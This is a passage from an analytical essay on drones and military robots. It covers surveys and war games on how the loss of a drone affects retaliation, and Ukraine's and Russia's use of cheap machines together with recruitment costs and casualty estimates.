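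Recent surveys on autonomous weapons are almost entirely about the weapon itself. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), ranging from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

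The last of these was the least popular in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The example was a defensive system, and one designed for invading a neighbor might have scored lower.

People's views of AI in general best predicted their support for its military uses. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of general willingness to use military force. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought rivals would have it too.

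Opposition to autonomous weapons also seems fairly easy to change. *Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment in which 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-approved operation against insurgents. People were initially reluctant to choose the autonomous drone, but many switched when told it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Telling them that a commander would be responsible for mistakes made no clear difference.

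Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about such risks, though the Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so findings about counterterrorism may also apply to wars between states.

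If these results hold up, public opinion will probably not stop governments from automating their armies, especially as the machines become more accurate. But the results provide very little evidence about whether the public would support more wars. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the commander was going to attack either way, and the only choice was which drone to send.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

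Experiments about starting a war leave out what happens when the other side shoots back. Lin-Greenberg has studied this with war games, surveys, and historical cases of American Cold War reconnaissance and Israeli drone use. He expected drones to make military operations more frequent but less likely to escalate.

In one of his games, seven teams of people with military experience acted as American planners in a crisis between two invented countries. Dakastan was an American ally, and its neighbor Katunia was thought to be training terrorists near the border. The teams had to photograph the training camp with an unarmed Predator drone, a crewed MC-12 aircraft that could collect similar intelligence, or both. One team sent both. The other six sent only the drone because they did not want to see captured Americans on television or risk more people on a rescue mission. One team also liked being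 able to deny that the drone was American.

This shows that officers will readily use a drone in place of a crewed aircraft, but because every team had to fly a mission, it doesn't show that they would fly missions they would otherwise have skipped. Lin-Greenberg's evidence for that comes from his survey of officers and some suggestive real cases. For instance, Iran rarely sent crewed aircraft into Pakistan, but its drones crossed the border several times in 2017.

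*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) then describes what teams did after Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Seven teams, with 28 players in total, again took part. Four were told they had lost a Predator drone, and three that they had lost an MC-12 and its crew of four. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike on Katunian forces, although they also tried to prevent a wider war. One team planned to hit only a single missile site, using an aircraft that would stay over friendly territory. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. They suggested diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force near the border.

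Seven games are too few for most statistical tests, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but chance alone would rarely produce this result. If three of the seven teams would have chosen to strike regardless of which aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have given all three the crewed aircraft only one time in 35.

The players' conversations help to explain the difference. Those who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But the drone teams also worried, more than Lin-Greenberg had expected, that doing nothing would make the United States look weak and invite an attack on a crewed plane. They wanted to respond in some way, but did not think the loss of a Predator justified a war.

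His survey of the 78 officers also separated the loss of an aircraft from the death of its pilot. The officers read that a rival had shot down an American spy plane in international airspace, then chose the response they would support most.

| What the rival shot down | No action, protest or sanctions | Show of force | Limited airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed plane, pilot killed | 19% | 24% | 57% |
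| Crewed plane, pilot captured | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| Crewed plane, pilot rescued | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| Drone | 63% | 16% | 21% |

A pilot's death made by far the biggest difference to whether officers wanted a military response. Lin-Greenberg also argues that officers see an attack on a crewed plane as more serious even when the pilot survives, because the attacker showed a willingness to kill. The evidence for that is thin in this sample: 10 of 19 officers wanted a military response when the pilot was rescued, compared with 7 of 19 for the drone. However, *Wargame of Drones* reports a survey of 158 officers that showed the same pattern.

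The historical cases mostly fit the experiments, although the incidents differ in more than whether a person was at risk. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia denied losing any aircraft. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian jet and its pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a supply convoy and imposed sanctions, but it did not attack Turkey itself, which is a member of NATO.

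During the Cold War, the United States usually refused to admit losing drones over Communist countries, even when their governments displayed the wreckage. When North Korea shot down a crewed reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, President Nixon sent a large naval force toward Korea but did not order a strike. Even many deaths do not always lead to retaliation, particularly when a larger war seems likely to follow.

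### The Global Hawk in 2019 and the Reaper in 2023

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. Tensions were already high because President Trump had withdrawn from the agreement limiting Iran's nuclear program. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that, because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a broader war.

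Trump's statements gave some support to this view. He told reporters that nobody had been in the drone and that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been. He later said he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States instead carried out a cyberattack and added sanctions.

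Trump had other reasons to hold back. He had campaigned against wars in the Middle East, he suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake, and Iran could have attacked oil tankers and American bases in the region. His restraint was fragile, because the strikes were nearly under way when he called them off. His account suggests that the expected Iranian deaths mattered as much as the drone's lack of a crew, because their number made the response seem excessive.

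Iran may also have chosen its target because the aircraft had no crew. One of its commanders said that an American aircraft with 35 people on board had been flying nearby, and that Iran had decided not to fire at it.

The second case involved a nuclear power. On March 14, 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a type of armed drone, over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one then hit its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The United States protested, published video from the drone and said it would keep flying wherever international law allowed, but it did not retaliate militarily.

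American officials mostly explained this by saying they did not want a conflict with Russia. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, said the Russians had clearly meant to harass the drone, but he was not sure they had meant to hit it. A collision that looks accidental is easier to forgive than a missile strike. The Biden administration had been trying for a year to arm Ukraine without fighting Russia directly, so it might have been cautious even if the aircraft had carried a crew.

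An incident over the same sea six months earlier gives some reason to think so. A Russian fighter released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane. Nobody was hurt, and Britain publicly accepted Russia's explanation that it was a technical malfunction, then resumed its flights with fighter escorts. We do not know what Britain would have done if the missile had killed the crew, but it did not retaliate for the near miss even though people were on board.

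The 2019 case is better evidence for Lin-Greenberg's theory because the president cited the lack of a crew on board as a reason for restraint. In 2023, uncertainty about Russia's intentions and fear of a wider war could explain the American response equally well.

Events after the Global Hawk incident also show how narrow this kind of restraint is, since a government that responds calmly to losing a machine may still use one to do something very provocative. In December 2019 a rocket killed an American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, the militia's supporters attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and Trump then ordered the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

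### More incidents, with milder responses

UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because governments think they are low-risk. Lin-Greenberg largely agrees, but argues in *The Remote Revolution* (2025) that the later response to a lost drone is also weaker. He does not claim that drones prevent war, and according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he sees a danger in leaders who treat drone use as having almost no consequences.

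Armies also shoot at drones more readily than at crewed aircraft. Amer Alnajar, who reviewed the book, reports that the officers Lin-Greenberg surveyed were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-made drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. In 2017, Pakistan shot down one of the intruding Iranian drones after letting earlier crewed flights go. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but they only intercepted the three Russian fighters that entered Estonian airspace that September.

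Drones could therefore cause either more or fewer retaliatory attacks overall. In the survey of 78 officers, 68 percent of those who read about a crewed aircraft wanted a military response (combining the three versions), compared with 37 percent of those who read about a drone. At those rates, drones reduce the number of military responses only if the number of shootdowns rises by a factor of less than about 1.8. If a government flies twice as many missions and the enemy is twice as likely to fire at each, there are four times as many shootdowns and a little more than twice as many military responses.

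These numbers are only an illustration. The war games suggest a much better trade-off, since none of the drone teams wanted a strike. Fewer people might die even with more military responses, because shooting down a drone does not kill a crew. The calculation also treats all responses as equally dangerous, although a show of force is much less likely than an airstrike to provoke a reply.

Alnajar's main criticism is that Lin-Greenberg never judges whether more frequent but less escalatory incidents add up to more or less total violence. He argues that the book's evidence concerns individual incidents, but that Lin-Greenberg gives policy advice as if drones changed whole conflicts, for example by suggesting that governments reconsider their restrictions on drone exports. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that drones shrink the bargaining range, which could make a war more likely even if each lost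 drone causes little anger.

I expect the weaker retaliation to benefit two great powers that patrol close to each other, but that depends on both governments treating their machines as unimportant. If a state treats every lost drone as an attack on its honor, or believes its rival will, it gets the extra incidents without the weaker retaliation.

### From one lost aircraft to a long war

The aircraft in the shootdown experiments were collecting intelligence and had killed nobody. In a war, one side's machines would be attacking the other side's soldiers, factories or cities. Lin-Greenberg's findings mostly concern how the machines' owner reacts to losing them. The owner might not be very angry, but the people under attack would have plenty of reason to retaliate.

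Losses also add up. One player called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset", which was reasonable when the rest of the American air force was intact. Lin-Greenberg expects governments to respond more forcefully if repeated attacks begin to weaken their ability to operate. Governments with few drones would reach that point sooner. If machines made up most of an army, destroying enough of them would leave the country defenseless. Its government could then consider launching a much larger attack, even if none of its soldiers had died.

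The war games ended before Katunia could respond, so they could not show how one decision leads to another. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had come from Syria and sent crewed jets to bomb the drone's control station. Syrian missiles shot down one of the jets. The crew survived, but Israel then reportedly destroyed more than half of Syria's air defenses, according to Alnajar. The incident began with an uncrewed aircraft, but people were at risk once Israel struck back.

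The participants were also mostly Americans, and those in the war games were planners rather than presidents. Katunia was much weaker than the United States. Players who had to consider an enemy's nuclear weapons might have been more cautious about avenging a crew, which would narrow the gap between their responses to losing crewed aircraft and losing drones. They might also have been more afraid of losing a drone that gave warning of a nuclear attack.

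The biggest gap in this research is how long wars last, which is where casualties seemed to matter most in Afghanistan and Iraq. In nearly all these experiments, participants consider a first attack or a first response, before the war has caused any losses. To test Hinton's claim properly, researchers would need to know whether people who supported a war at the start still did after three years of losing only machines, which they cannot learn from a short survey about an imaginary country.

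## Ukraine and Russia: mass use of cheap machines in a war still short of soldiers

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and by late 2026 both armies were using cheap machines in greater numbers than in any earlier war. Even so, Russia is paying record sums for new soldiers, Ukraine cannot fill its brigades, and hundreds of thousands of people have died, so the machines have not simply taken the place of soldiers.

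### Drones and ground robots by late 2026

Most of the machines that kill people in this war are small aircraft. The most common is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which carries an explosive charge. Its pilot wears a video headset and steers it into the target. Ukraine built about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, and its Defense Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. Russia also makes millions of them.

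Drones probably cause most of the casualties on both sides. In early 2025 a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee put their share at about 70 percent. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses, including killed and wounded, at 68,104 in November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*. That month Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military that operates drones, struck more than 20,000 Russian soldiers, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026). On these figures that branch caused about 29 percent of Russian losses. The share for all drones would be higher, because ordinary brigades also fly many of their own. Both counts come from the Ukrainian military, which has reasons to exaggerate.

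*Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) describes a "kill zone" near the front, where so many Russian FPV drones are in the air that ordinary vehicles can no longer bring supplies, rotate troops or collect the wounded.

Bidochko (2026) explains in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that the last few kilometers of the supply line are the hardest. Trucks can reach distribution points in the rear. From there, loads move to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each transfer reduces how much gets through and creates a pattern that Russian reconnaissance can spot. Drones have also forced units to scatter and dig in, so the units need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials. Some soldiers have had to walk up to 25 kilometers to reach or leave their positions.

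Ukraine has filled much of this gap with ground robots, which are uncrewed land vehicles for supply, evacuation or combat. According to Farrell, they completed 7,511 missions in January 2026, or about 240 a day, and 31,398 in October, or more than 1,000 a day. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that they reached that level in August. The Defense Ministry takes its numbers from a system in which units log each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment. Units therefore have a good reason to record every mission, and perhaps to overcount.

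Very few of these missions involve fighting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 percent of tasks are supply or evacuation and about 2 percent are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons in January 2026, and the brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), from Ukraine's state news agency Укрінформ, describes all 31,398 missions in October as supply or evacuation. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly take over labor and add little killing power.

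Ukraine's ground robots ease the manpower restraint on Ukraine by making its soldiers last longer, while its aerial drones tighten the restraint on Russia by making Russian soldiers run out faster.

Russia uses ground robots too. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses force Russia to put soldiers and armored vehicles back on supply runs. The claim is plausible, but the figure of 4,000 for 2026 alone is doubtful because a separate General Staff tally puts Russia's robot losses at 3,213 for the whole war. The larger figure may include robots that Ukraine hit without destroying.

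### The soldier and the seventh robot

One rescue shows that a commander can keep sending machines after losses at which he would not keep sending people. A Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His comrades sent six ground robots to rescue him and lost all six. The seventh brought him back alive, completing a 64-kilometer mission.

Bidochko says the operation looks disastrous if one counts only equipment, but was worthwhile compared with repeatedly sending rescue teams over the same ground. A sensible commander would probably have stopped after losing one team, and certainly after losing two, so the realistic alternatives were to lose a few rescuers or to leave the man where he was. The six robots therefore saved him and perhaps a handful of others. This was possible because their owners could accept a failure rate that would have been intolerable with human crews.

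A rescue near Pokrovsk in March 2026 shows the drawbacks of evacuating wounded soldiers by robot. Commanders judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a robot called a Bizon. It traveled about 12 kilometers each way, and the round trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit it on the way, and its operators briefly lost contact. The wounded soldier survived, but someone with severe bleeding might have died in that time.

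### The assault by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported an attack by 28 armed Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to the channels' breakdown, repeated in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 robots carried two AT4 anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were packed with explosives to blow up in the Russian positions.

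The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reports in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) that Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent the robots against a Russian motor rifle division near the Zherebets river. Operators steered them remotely, and no Ukrainian infantry took part.

The Russians said the attack failed because their reconnaissance found the robots, and FPV drones and drones dropping explosives then stopped them, as 24 Канал's *Тривожний дзвіночок* (2026) reports. The Russian channels had reasons both to exaggerate the threat and to claim a victory. But some Ukrainian and Western writers accept that the Russians repelled the assault, including Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*.

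The attack may have failed because none of the 28 robots reportedly carried a weapon for shooting down drones, so once the Russians had seen them they were as exposed as any other vehicle in the kill zone. Radio control is also harder on the ground than in the air, because hills and vegetation block the signal and the enemy can jam it. According to 24 Канал, larger robot attacks will need fiber-optic cables, which are immune to jamming, or enough AI for the robots to carry on without a signal. It is not clear whether jamming contributed to this failure.

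If the robots had reached the trenches, they could have destroyed them but probably not held them, because no infantry followed to search dugouts, take prisoners and stop the Russians from coming back.

In an earlier attack on the same front, on March 19, 2026, Russia sent more than 500 infantry with 28 armored vehicles and over 100 motorcycles, buggies and quad bikes, according to a Third Army Corps account reported by UNITED24 Media. The corps said it stopped them in about four hours. Both assaults seem to have failed, but the later one put only machines at risk on the attacking side, instead of hundreds of people.

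The smaller loss makes it easier to try again. Axe expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next group might get through. The risk of casualties barely restrains Ukraine from this kind of attack, so the remaining limits are the price of the machines and the time needed to replace them.

Some smaller robot attacks have worked. In May 2026 Ukraine's 100th Mechanized Brigade used three robots against a Russian position. One distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. In July an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets. Ukrainian commandos had raided this Russian-held strip of coast in person two years earlier.

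Robots seem to have been most useful when they supported soldiers. The Third Army Corps says it retook more than 176 square kilometers around Lyman in September and October 2026. According to Mykola Zinkevych, who commands one of its robot units, machines did up to 80 percent of the supply work and 90 percent of the evacuation of the wounded. 24 Канал says they in effect replaced about 6,000 infantry. If that is roughly right, robots helped the offensive substantially, although soldiers presumably still had to take the ground.

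### Fewer recruits for more money

Russia still recruits soldiers in large numbers despite its mass use of cheap machines. In *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (2026), the economist Janis Kluge uses signing bonuses in regional budgets to estimate that Russia recruited about 327,000 new contract soldiers from January through November 2026, down 12 percent from 371,000 in the same months of 2025. The estimate for November alone is about 30,200, 17 percent fewer than a year before.

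Russia recruited fewer soldiers, but recruitment spending in the 40 or more regions that Kluge tracks rose by 28 percent, from 220.8 billion to 283 billion rubles. If these regions supplied the same share of Russia's recruits in both years, each recruit cost them about 45 percent more. The average regional signing bonus rose by 31 percent to 1.68 million rubles, roughly a year and a half of average Russian pay.

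Russia can still buy soldiers, whereas Frederick could not buy trained infantry in time at almost any price. But most of the soldiers Russia buys have little training, and their price keeps rising. It may be rising partly because the men most willing to fight for money signed up first, and because employers short of workers are bidding against the army. Drones probably also raise the price, because volunteers who know how dangerous the front has become will want more money to go.

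Recruitment and spending have both fallen in at least one region. In November the finance ministry of Bashkortostan, a republic that has sent many soldiers to the war, proposed cutting the recruitment budget from 13.6 billion to 12.6 billion rubles because fewer people were signing up. Kluge estimates that the republic recruited 11,300 soldiers in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with 13,400 in the same months of 2025. Its payouts fell from 16.2 billion to about 10.8 billion rubles.

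So far, the cost of recruiting soldiers seems to have strained Russia's budget without forcing the government to limit the war. Kluge expects recruitment, including federal and company bonuses and payments to recruiting agents, to cost more than 1 trillion rubles in 2026. Russia budgeted about 13 trillion for national defense that year. The government can raise another trillion, but it now has to do so every year for a slightly smaller intake.

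A shortage of soldiers may be closer to restraining Russia. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (Jones and McCabe, 2026), a July CSIS report on the war's costs for Russia, found that the country was suffering more than 30,000 casualties a month in 2026 and recruiting only about 27,000 soldiers, according to NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026). Many wounded soldiers return to duty, so the army does not necessarily shrink by the difference. But if the Ukrainian count of 68,104 for November is anywhere near correct, Russia's losses that month were more than twice its recruitment.

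Ukraine is even shorter of people. Livingstone (2026) reported in *'We don't have infantry'* in February that frontline units often had only 50 to 60 percent of the soldiers they were meant to have, and some as few as 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front, about one every 400 to 800 meters. Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said some 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were avoiding mobilization.

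Machines have clearly loosened the manpower restraint in Ukraine. In any earlier war, an army with one soldier every half a kilometer could not have held a line against a large attacker. Ukraine still has too few soldiers, but it can hold its line because drones watch the gaps and attack whatever enters them.

The fiscal limit on Ukraine's war also depends partly on other countries. In December 2025 the European Union agreed to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros over two years, which the EU would raise by borrowing. As with Britain's subsidies to Prussia, taxpayers elsewhere bear part of the cost, so Ukraine can fight for longer than its own tax revenue would allow.

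### How many soldiers have died

Neither government publishes a full account of its dead. The most careful independent work on Russian deaths comes from two exiled news organizations, Mediazona and Meduza. Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and a team of volunteers keep a list of soldiers whose deaths they have confirmed by name from relatives' posts, local news and official statements. The list had reached 286,000 names by November 6, 2026, according to Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026). This count is a minimum, because many families never announce a death.

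In November 2026 two hacker groups gave journalists millions of death records they had stolen from Russia's state statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) explains how the journalists checked them. The records contain no names, and most deaths appear several times because officials add or correct details. The team first reduced about 45 million entries from two overlapping databases to 11.7 million separate deaths from all causes since 2021. They then compared these deaths with their list of names, the national register of inheritance cases, other leaked databases and court rulings. They concluded that the data was genuine and that at least 490,000 Russian soldiers had been killed and registered as dead by the end of September.

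The figure of 490,000 leaves out soldiers whose deaths have not yet been registered. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that late registrations have become much more common since 2024. It uses statistical methods to estimate how many deaths will eventually be registered, including those of missing soldiers, and puts the total at about 700,000. A companion article, Meduza's *At least 720,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine by fall 2026* (2026), gives a slightly higher figure in its title. The 490,000 is solid, but the rest of the total depends on what happened to the missing soldiers.

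Estimates of Ukrainian deaths are much less certain. CSIS estimates 125,000 to 150,000, according to The Debrief. President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a far lower figure of about 50,000, reported in 24 Канал's *Украина потеряла около 50 тысяч солдат на поле боя* (2026), but he counted deaths on the battlefield and said many more soldiers were missing. The BBC has given a figure of 200,000. That is close to the combined number of killed and missing recorded by UALosses, a project that lists Ukrainian losses by name, according to Радіо Свобода's *Зеленський стверджує, що сили РФ втратили вбитими приблизно 700 тисяч осіб*.

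| Who made the estimate | Date | Russian soldiers killed | Ukrainian soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediazona and Meduza | September 2026 | About 700,000 | None given |
| Jones and McCabe (CSIS) | June 2026 | Up to 450,000 | 125,000–150,000 |
| President Zelensky | July 2026 | About 700,000 | About 50,000, with many more missing |
| BBC | February 2026 | None given | 200,000 |
| UALosses | By August 2026 | None given | Nearly 100,000, with almost as many missing |

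The CSIS figure for Russia looks too low as a total. It is close to the number of deaths officials had registered by then, so the gap between it and the journalists' estimate probably consists mostly of missing soldiers. For Ukraine, any total from 125,000 to 200,000 seems reasonable.

Estimates that include the wounded also vary. CSIS estimates about 1.4 million Russian casualties and 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian ones. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 8, 2026* (2026) cites a former senior Western official who in February put Russian casualties at 1 million and Ukrainian casualties at 250,000 to 300,000.

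The most important change for this subject is in the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses. CSIS thinks Russia lost two or three soldiers for every Ukrainian during much of the war, but nearly eight in the first half of 2026, in large part because of Ukrainian drones. At that ratio, Russian losses of at least 30,000 a month would mean about 4,000 Ukrainian losses. The earlier totals in CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* imply an average of roughly 12,000 Ukrainian casualties a month up to the end of 2025.

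If these estimates are right, Ukraine's monthly casualties fell by about two-thirds in the same period that its robot missions began to multiply. I would not rely much on the exact size of the fall, because small errors in the totals make a large difference to a six-month change. Ukraine was also mostly defending, and defenders usually lose fewer soldiers. Still, so many drones and robots very likely saved some lives.

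### Why the Kremlin avoids another mobilization

Russia could raise far more soldiers by calling up reservists, as it did in September 2022. Many Russians expected another call-up after the parliamentary elections of September 2026, but it had not come by mid-October, according to Eckel's *Russia Still Needs More Soldiers*. The authorities were instead using "creeping" mobilization, which combines inventive and coercive recruiting.

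The first call-up probably explains much of this caution. Hundreds of thousands of men left the country to avoid it, and President Putin's approval rating fell from 83 to 77 percent within a month, according to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. The drop was small by most countries' standards, but the government had until then told Russians that the war would hardly affect them. Another call-up would also take workers from an economy already short of them.

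Losing volunteers and prisoners does less political damage than losing mobilized men. Mediazona and the BBC had named 242,747 dead Russian soldiers by late August, including over 88,600 volunteers, 26,600 recruited prisoners and 20,000 mobilized men (Basmat, 2026, *Over 242,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation*). A volunteer's family may grieve just as much, but he signed a contract, often for a sum that changed his family's life, and his neighbors need not fear that they will be next.

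Casualties therefore do constrain Russia, mainly in how it recruits soldiers. The Kremlin fights with a smaller army than it could raise, and may have missed the chance of a quicker victory as a result. But this constraint has not ended the war or obviously reduced Putin's aims.

The bonuses also show that a government can use money, without any robots, to limit the opposition that casualties cause at home. Russia pays people to accept a risk that it does not dare impose on everyone, much as Britain paid for regiments from Brunswick. Censorship and the punishment of critics also discourage protest, so the money alone does not explain the lack of it. Still, Hinton's worry that governments will find war easier when voters' relatives are not dying applies in part to Russia's paid army, and would apply more fully to an army of machines.

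Ukraine has avoided the unpopular step of conscripting people under 25. In 2024 its government lowered the draft age from 27 to 25 but resisted American pressure to lower it to 18, partly because the country has so few people in their early twenties. It has accepted half-empty brigades and bought more machines rather than send more of its youngest adults to the front.

### Why so many people still die

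A robot that carries ammunition protects the soldier who would otherwise have carried it, but drones have created far more danger for everyone else near the front than these robots have removed.

The danger may also make wounds more deadly. Ukraine's General Staff had counted 1,555,700 Russian casualties by October 13, according to The Kyiv Independent's *General Staff* (2026). If about 700,000 Russians were dead by then, nearly half of all casualties had died, compared with about a quarter in most modern wars. Either the General Staff has missed many of the wounded or wounded Russians are dying unusually often. The second is plausible, because drones keep ambulances away from the front and can attack a wounded man as he lies there. Robots are partly a remedy for this problem.

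Neither side can take or hold ground without still sending soldiers forward. Russia gained a net 1,114 square miles (about 2,900 square kilometers), or about 0.5 percent of Ukraine, in the year to mid-July 2026, according to Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 15, 2026* (2026). At 30,000 casualties a month, Russia would have suffered about 125 casualties for each square kilometer gained. Fedorov gave a figure of 156 for the Donetsk region. He wants to raise it above 200, where he believes Russia could no longer advance. Ukraine is thus deliberately using drones to tighten the limit that manpower places on Russia.

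Both armies also look for ways to get people past the drones. According to Axe (2026), in *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways*, nine hours of fog on November 13 cut Ukrainian drone flights in half, and Russia used the chance to send armored vehicles and infantry toward the last large Ukrainian-held cities in Donetsk. Ukrainian forces still spotted one armored column nine miles from the contested ground, and it was doomed. Ukraine's attacks in 2026 included a 15-kilometer underground assault, according to UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. Commanders would be unlikely to wait for fog or send troops underground if robots could do the job.

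Finally, each side can use the lives it saves to fight for longer. Suppose an army has *S* more soldiers than it needs to hold its front. It permanently loses *L* soldiers a month and recruits *R*. If *L* is larger than *R*, it can continue for *S*/(*L* − *R*) months, and by then it will have lost

*L* × *S*/(*L* − *R*)

soldiers in all. Take an army with 100,000 soldiers to spare that loses 35,000 a month and recruits 25,000. It lasts 10 months and loses 350,000. If robots reduce its losses to 30,000 a month, it lasts 20 months and loses 600,000. The robots save 5,000 soldiers every month, and yet the total goes up by 250,000. If losses fall below 25,000 a month, the army never runs out of soldiers at all, and something else has to end the war.

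These numbers are invented, and the result holds only if the army fights until it has no one left to spare. A government that would have made peace after six months anyway loses fewer people, 180,000 instead of 210,000 in this example. But the mechanism fits Ukraine fairly well. Without drones and robots, its half-empty brigades might have collapsed or its government might have had to accept Russia's terms. Machines also reduce the number of soldiers an army needs to hold its front, which makes *S* larger in the formula.

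Even if cheap machines have prolonged the war, Ukraine wouldn't necessarily be better off without them. A shorter war could have meant defeat, and Ukrainians who have seen Russian occupation have good reason to think that people would also die after a defeat, so a longer war may be the better of two bad outcomes.

The same machines can also shorten a war by killing the enemy's soldiers faster than it can replace them, as Fedorov is trying to do. In the formula, Ukraine's robots lower its *L* while its drones raise Russia's. Whether the war gets longer or shorter depends on which army reaches its limit first. Russia's falling recruitment and rising losses in late 2026 suggest that it may be getting closer to its limit, but the Kremlin could still order another mobilization before accepting defeat.

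### How far the case applies to other wars

This war provides evidence about how machines affect the intensity and length of fighting, but not about whether they make wars more likely to start. Russia invaded in 2022 with soldiers and tanks, expecting to win within days, and both sides acquired most of their machines afterwards.

Of the two countries, only Russia is a great power. Ukraine can damage Russian refineries and air bases, but it has no nuclear weapons and cannot threaten Russia's survival. Two great powers would have more to lose from a long war, but also larger industries to sustain one.

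The stakes are very high for both sides. Ukrainians are fighting for their independence, and Putin has argued that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. Fearon's model implies that governments that care this much will accept enormous losses with or without machines. The war is therefore a poor guide to a dispute over an uninhabited island, where a government that might stop after a few hundred deaths might keep fighting if it lost only a few hundred drones.

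Most drones and robots also still need a human operator, often one close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt. But Ukraine has begun to use AI to help with aiming, and 24 Канал describes a tactic in which heavy drones drop robots more than 10 kilometers behind Russian lines, and the robots then make their own way to the target. A force that needed far fewer operators might loosen the manpower restraint much more than anything in Ukraine so far.

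The hardest problem in measuring how drones have affected the number of deaths is that no one has fought the same war without them. The nearest comparison is the war's first year, when artillery caused most of the deaths and losses were already very heavy. Since then both sides have laid vast minefields, dug deeper defenses, run short of shells at different times and replaced many of their best soldiers with older and less trained ones. Any of these changes could have raised or lowered the number of deaths, and there is no reliable way to separate their effects from those of the drones.

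## What a machine force costs: American drone purchases and the price of stopping cheap attacks

A small attack drone costs a few thousand dollars, but a government fighting with such drones needs hundreds of thousands of them, people to fly and repair them, and a steady flow of replacements, because an expendable drone may not survive its first day. The government also has to stop the enemy's machines, often with missiles that cost far more than what they hit.

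These costs are easiest to trace in the United States. It publishes much of its military budget, it has been trying since 2023 to buy cheap machines in large numbers, and in 2026 it used up much of its stock of interceptors in the war with Iran.

### What the Pentagon has bought

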